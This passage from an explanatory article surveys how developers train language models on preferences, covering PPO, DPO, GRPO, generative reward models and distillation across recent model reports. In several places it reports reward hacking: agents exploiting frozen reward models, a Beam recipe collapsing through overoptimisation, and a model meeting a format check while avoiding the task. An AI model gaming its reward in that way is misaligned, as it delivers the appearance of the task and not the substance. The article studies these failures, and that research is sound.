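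Of these remedies, only fresh human labels add information about the errors. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to endless rallies. Ibarz and colleagues found that agents persistently exploited the reward model only when it was frozen. When labels arrived throughout training, people could rate the exploiting behavior as worse soon after it began. In a related test, Lee and colleagues used 200 human comparisons to teach a simulated walker to use both legs, after a hand-written reward had produced one that hopped on a single leg.

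This evidence comes from games and simulated robots, where a person can judge a clip in seconds. Language models may benefit just as much, but only if developers have people judge some of the model's new responses and retrain the reward model on those judgments. Online DPO with an unchanged reward model keeps generating new responses, but the reward model repeats the same errors when it labels them.

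New labels don't remove the labellers' mistakes. In the Atari experiments, people gave the wrong label 5% to 10% of the time, which did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge. In that game they also punished the character's deaths, though deaths don't lower the score, and the agent learned to do very little.

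## Which methods do developers use for preference training?

OpenAI's early RLHF models used PPO with a critic. In 2019, Ziegler and colleagues used PPO to train GPT-2 to continue text in a chosen style and to summarise articles. Stiennon and colleagues applied it to summaries of Reddit posts in 2020, and the InstructGPT team extended it to general requests in 2022. The 2020 and 2022 projects both started the critic as a copy of the reward model, which Yuan and colleagues linked to PPO's collapse on long responses.

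DPO then spread among developers of open models. Meta chose it for Llama 3 in 2024 after finding that it needed less compute than PPO for large models and produced models that followed instructions better. Later that year, the research institute Ai2 trained its Tülu 3 models with DPO on preference pairs and PPO on verifiable rewards. Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 with DPO on stored pairs and then with GRPO and a reward model.

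*DeepSeekMath* introduced GRPO, but Wei and colleagues trace its popularity to DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from January 2025. They write that open-source developers largely stopped using critics after R1. R1's reasoning ability came mainly from rule-based rewards, so GRPO's reputation comes from a task other than preference training.

### Eight models from 2025 and 2026

The table below covers eight models whose developers have published an account of their training. Five of the accounts are 2025 reports on Gemma 3, Qwen3, Kimi K2, Olmo 3 and Nemotron 3 Nano. The other three are *DeepSeek-V4* (2026); *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), on a coding model from JetBrains; and the Reflection team's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. Later models from the same developers may use other methods.

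| Model | Algorithm for preferences | Source of the preference reward | Same algorithm for verifiable rewards? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 (Google) | BOND, which trains the policy to imitate the best of several samples | Scalar reward models with averaged weights | Yes |
| Qwen3 (Alibaba) | Reinforcement learning (the report names GRPO for the reasoning stage) | Scalar reward model, plus a judge that sees reference answers | Both kinds of reward share the final stage |
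| Kimi K2 (Moonshot) | Squared loss with a group baseline | The model's own pairwise judgements, guided by written rubrics | Yes |
| Olmo 3 (Ai2) | DPO | Pairs of responses from a stronger and a weaker model | No, a variant of GRPO |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | GRPO | A generative reward model that compares pairs | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V4 | GRPO | The policy itself as judge, guided by written rubrics | Yes |
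| Mellum 2 (JetBrains) | None | None | GRPO variant, for verifiable rewards only |
| Beam (Reflection) | GRPO | A pairwise judge with a nine-part rubric | Yes |

A generative reward model is a language model that judges responses in text, often after writing out its reasoning, whereas a scalar reward model outputs only a number. Of these eight models, only the two oldest, from the first half of 2025, still used scalar reward models. Eight models are too few to establish an industry-wide trend, but they suggest that the source of the reward has changed more than the algorithm that uses it.

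Olmo 3 is the clearest case of using separate algorithms for the two kinds of reward, but the division isn't complete, because a language model judged some chat responses during the later reinforcement learning stage. When Meta announced Llama 4 in 2025, it described using online reinforcement learning and then a light round of DPO to correct remaining problems with response quality.

Alibaba has since changed its algorithm. Qwen's *GSPO* (2025) introduced the variant of GRPO with one importance ratio per response because GRPO became unstable in long training runs and caused "irreversible model collapse". The announcement concerns large-scale reinforcement learning in general and doesn't establish which algorithm Alibaba uses for preferences. It also predates Qwen4-35B-A3B by well over a year. Alibaba released that model's weights in December 2026, according to TechNode's *Alibaba opens Qwen4-35B-A3B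 with multimodal input and million-token context* (2026).

### How DeepSeek replaced its reward models

Before DeepSeek changed how it made learned rewards, it was wary of using them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which reconstructs how several research projects developed, quotes the first version of DeepSeek's R1 report. For R1-Zero, an experimental model trained only by reinforcement learning, the developers used rules to reward correct answers and formatting. They avoided a neural reward model because it "may suffer from reward hacking in the large-scale reinforcement learning process". The finished R1 did use reward models, for helpfulness and harmlessness, in a final stage of training.

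For tasks that a program can't check, *DeepSeek-V4* describes using written rubrics and a generative reward model instead of a scalar one. The policy itself acts as the generative reward model, and reinforcement learning trains both its judging and its writing. According to the paper, a scalar reward model needs extensive human annotation, while a model that can reason about a rubric needs only a small, varied set of annotations.

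They also describe the resulting scores as highly robust. That may be true on average, but a model that judges its own work could miss the same errors twice. Human labels can catch such errors only if the labeled examples include them, which is less likely with a small set.

### A preference run in detail

Reflection describes its preference training for Beam in unusual detail. It trained two models from the same starting point, one for reasoning and computer tasks and one for conversation, safety and following instructions. The second learned from human preferences.

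For each open-ended prompt, Reflection chose a fixed "anchor" answer from another model. A judge compared the policy's answer with the anchor on nine attributes, including correctness, coverage, focus and tone, and gave one of five verdicts, from strongly disfavoured to strongly favoured. The training system converted the verdict to a number between 0 and 1, subtracted a penalty for length, and passed the result to GRPO. The judge saw the two answers in the same order for every response to a prompt, so any constant bonus for coming first cancelled out when GRPO subtracted the group's mean.

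Two other kinds of reward worked less well. When the judge scored each response on its own, the scores in a group covered only about a quarter of the available range. GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which widens that range again but also amplifies the judge's errors. When the team used the judge's preference logits instead of its verdicts, answers that were only slightly better received close to the maximum reward.

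The anchor's quality mattered for a similar reason. The policy beat weak anchors too easily from the start, and by the end of training it also beat answers from mid-sized models too easily. Reflection dropped the 2.6% of prompts that had no accurate, up-to-date candidate anchor.

The judge also needed regular correction. Every two weeks, people compared new responses from the latest versions of the model with anchor answers on 200 to 300 prompts. Five people labelled each pair, and Reflection averaged the labels of the three who agreed most. Coverage mattered most to them in early versions, but focus became more important as the model improved, presumably because it had stopped leaving things out and started to say too much.

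In the first version of this recipe, the model's rating in Reflection's automated contests peaked early and then collapsed through overoptimisation, as the policy exploited the reward model. The second version used stronger judges and anchors, but its rating levelled off early. After further fixes for reward hacking, the third version kept improving throughout training. Based on the automated contests, the model was expected to beat GLM-5.2, another open-weight model, 56.5% of the time, and human raters preferred it 56.3% of the time. This is good evidence that the judge agreed with people on average. Because Reflection changed several things between versions, the results don't show how much the fresh labels contributed.

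### Several rewards in one run

The same run also trained Beam's conversational model on other rewards. On factual questions, a correct answer scored 1, admitting ignorance scored 0.5 and a wrong answer scored 0, so answering had a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance only if the model had more than a 50% chance of being right. For requests with a fixed format or a required word, a program checked the constraint and a judge checked that the response addressed the request. Reflection added the judge because the model, when trained with the program alone, had learned to meet the constraint while avoiding the task.

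Using one algorithm makes it easy to mix such rewards, but training on one reward can affect behaviour on the others. Some of Reflection's training tasks required the model to ask a simulated user for missing information, and it then began asking unnecessary questions in ordinary conversation. Reflection responded by reducing the preference reward for responses that asked needless follow-up questions or asked for clarification instead of answering.

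Mellum 2's developers avoided these problems by using no preference reward. *Mellum2 Technical Report* explains that a program could check the answer to every training prompt, so the team didn't need a reward model "whose noise could dominate the gradient signal". This applied to both versions of the model, including the one meant for following instructions. The choice is reasonable for a coding model, but it wouldn't work for a request such as the apology to a professor.

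### Merging specialists by distillation

In some recent models, the last stage of training doesn't use rewards. DeepSeek trained separate specialists for V4 with GRPO and then combined them through on-policy distillation. The final model, called the student, writes its own responses and learns to match the token probabilities of a specialist, called the teacher. *DeepSeek-V4* gives the loss as a weighted sum over the specialists:

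loss = Σ wᵢ · KL(π ‖ πᵢ)

Here π is the student, πᵢ is specialist i and wᵢ is its weight. The student learned from more than ten specialists. This stage replaced the final round of reinforcement learning on mixed tasks that DeepSeek had used for V3.2. The developers say that distillation largely avoids the performance loss that often comes with mixed training or with averaging the specialists' parameters.

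Distillation is closely related to the standard RLHF objective, which amounts to reducing the policy's divergence from the optimal policy π⋆. If a specialist had reached π⋆ for its reward, moving the student towards that specialist would improve the same objective without computing a reward. Real specialists fall short of π⋆, and the student learns their errors too.

The student also gets much denser feedback than in GRPO. Distillation can use the log-ratio between teacher and student on each sampled token as the advantage in a policy-gradient update. DeepSeek found this noisy and often unstable, so it calculates the divergence over the whole vocabulary at each position. Reflection does the same for Beam and found that it took about as long as the sampled version.

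For Beam, the conversational teacher supervised all conversation and safety prompts, the reasoning teacher supervised mathematics and code, and each supervised half of the instruction-following responses. The merged model scored 79.3% on IFBench, a test of following instructions, compared with 77.3% for the conversational teacher. On the 2026 AIME, it scored 96.9%, compared with 97.3% for the reasoning teacher. Preference training in a separate model can therefore still shape the final one.

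### Value-based and Nash methods in released models

Seven models in the table had preference training, and none of the algorithms named for them is Q-learning or a Nash method. This evidence comes from a small set of public documents, and developers may use such methods without publishing them. Manning describes value-based methods that replay old data, such as deep Q-networks, as rarely used in RLHF for language models and less natural for generating text.

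Two projects came close to value-based learning. Kimi K2 used a squared loss related to OAPL's, and DeepSeek tried a search guided by a learned value model while developing R1. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* reports that DeepSeek abandoned this approach because the value model was hard to train, which kept the model from improving itself through repeated search.

Pairwise judges make training in some of these systems similar to Nash learning. Beam's judge compares every response with a fixed answer, so training optimizes the policy against one fixed opponent. Kimi K2 and Nemotron 3 Nano compare the current policy's responses with one another. A response's average result estimates its win rate against the current policy, which is the reward in Nash self-play. The resemblance is partial, since Nemotron's judge also scores each response individually, and neither developer presents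 its method as a search for a Nash policy.

Reflection's data offer some support for using a single scale of quality. In its analysis of people's ratings on nine attributes, one general factor had a correlation of 0.95 with their overall preferences, which Reflection describes as matching the Bradley-Terry assumptions. This shows that the attributes mostly rise and fall together. However, the analysis doesn't test for cyclic preferences, and keeping only the three most similar labels out of five removes some of the disagreement that could produce them.

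### Reasons given and reasons inferred

*DeepSeekMath* explains that GRPO drops the critic because a critic uses extra memory and computation and is hard to make accurate at every token when only the last one receives a score. Wei and colleagues report that other open-source developers cite the same two problems and also say that the code is simpler without a critic.

These reasons explain why developers choose GRPO over PPO, but not why so many use the same algorithm for preferences and verifiable rewards. A likely explanation is convenience. If a developer's system already generates responses, scores them and updates the policy, a preference judge is just another source of scores, while DPO needs its own data and loss. This inference is consistent with the reports, but neither DeepSeek nor Reflection gives convenience as a reason for choosing GRPO.

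DeepSeek's later work suggests that the company no longer expects much from new algorithms. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes the usual sequence of fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distillation, with no new post-training method. The developers credit essentially all of the post-training gains to larger, more varied and more easily checked data and training environments. Because they kept the training procedure fixed, their results can't show what another algorithm would have added. The model was good enough that in September DeepSeek (2026) began sending it all requests for the larger V4-Pro, until V4.1-Pro is ready.

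Developers may return to using critics, but the recent successes that Wei and colleagues cite, the methods VAPO and SAO, come from mathematics and code, so they are weak evidence about preference training.

### Developers that don't publish their method

The table leaves out the strongest models because their developers publish much less about training. OpenAI confirmed in its 2023 GPT-4 report that it had used RLHF, but withheld the training method, citing competition and safety. Anthropic's 2025 system card for Claude 4 mentions human feedback and training on written principles, and Google's 2025 report on Gemini 2.5 mentions verifiable rewards and generative reward models. Neither names the algorithm that updates the policy. The public record therefore mostly covers developers of open-weight models. Companies with more computing power have less need to save memory by dropping the critic,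 so they may have chosen different methods.
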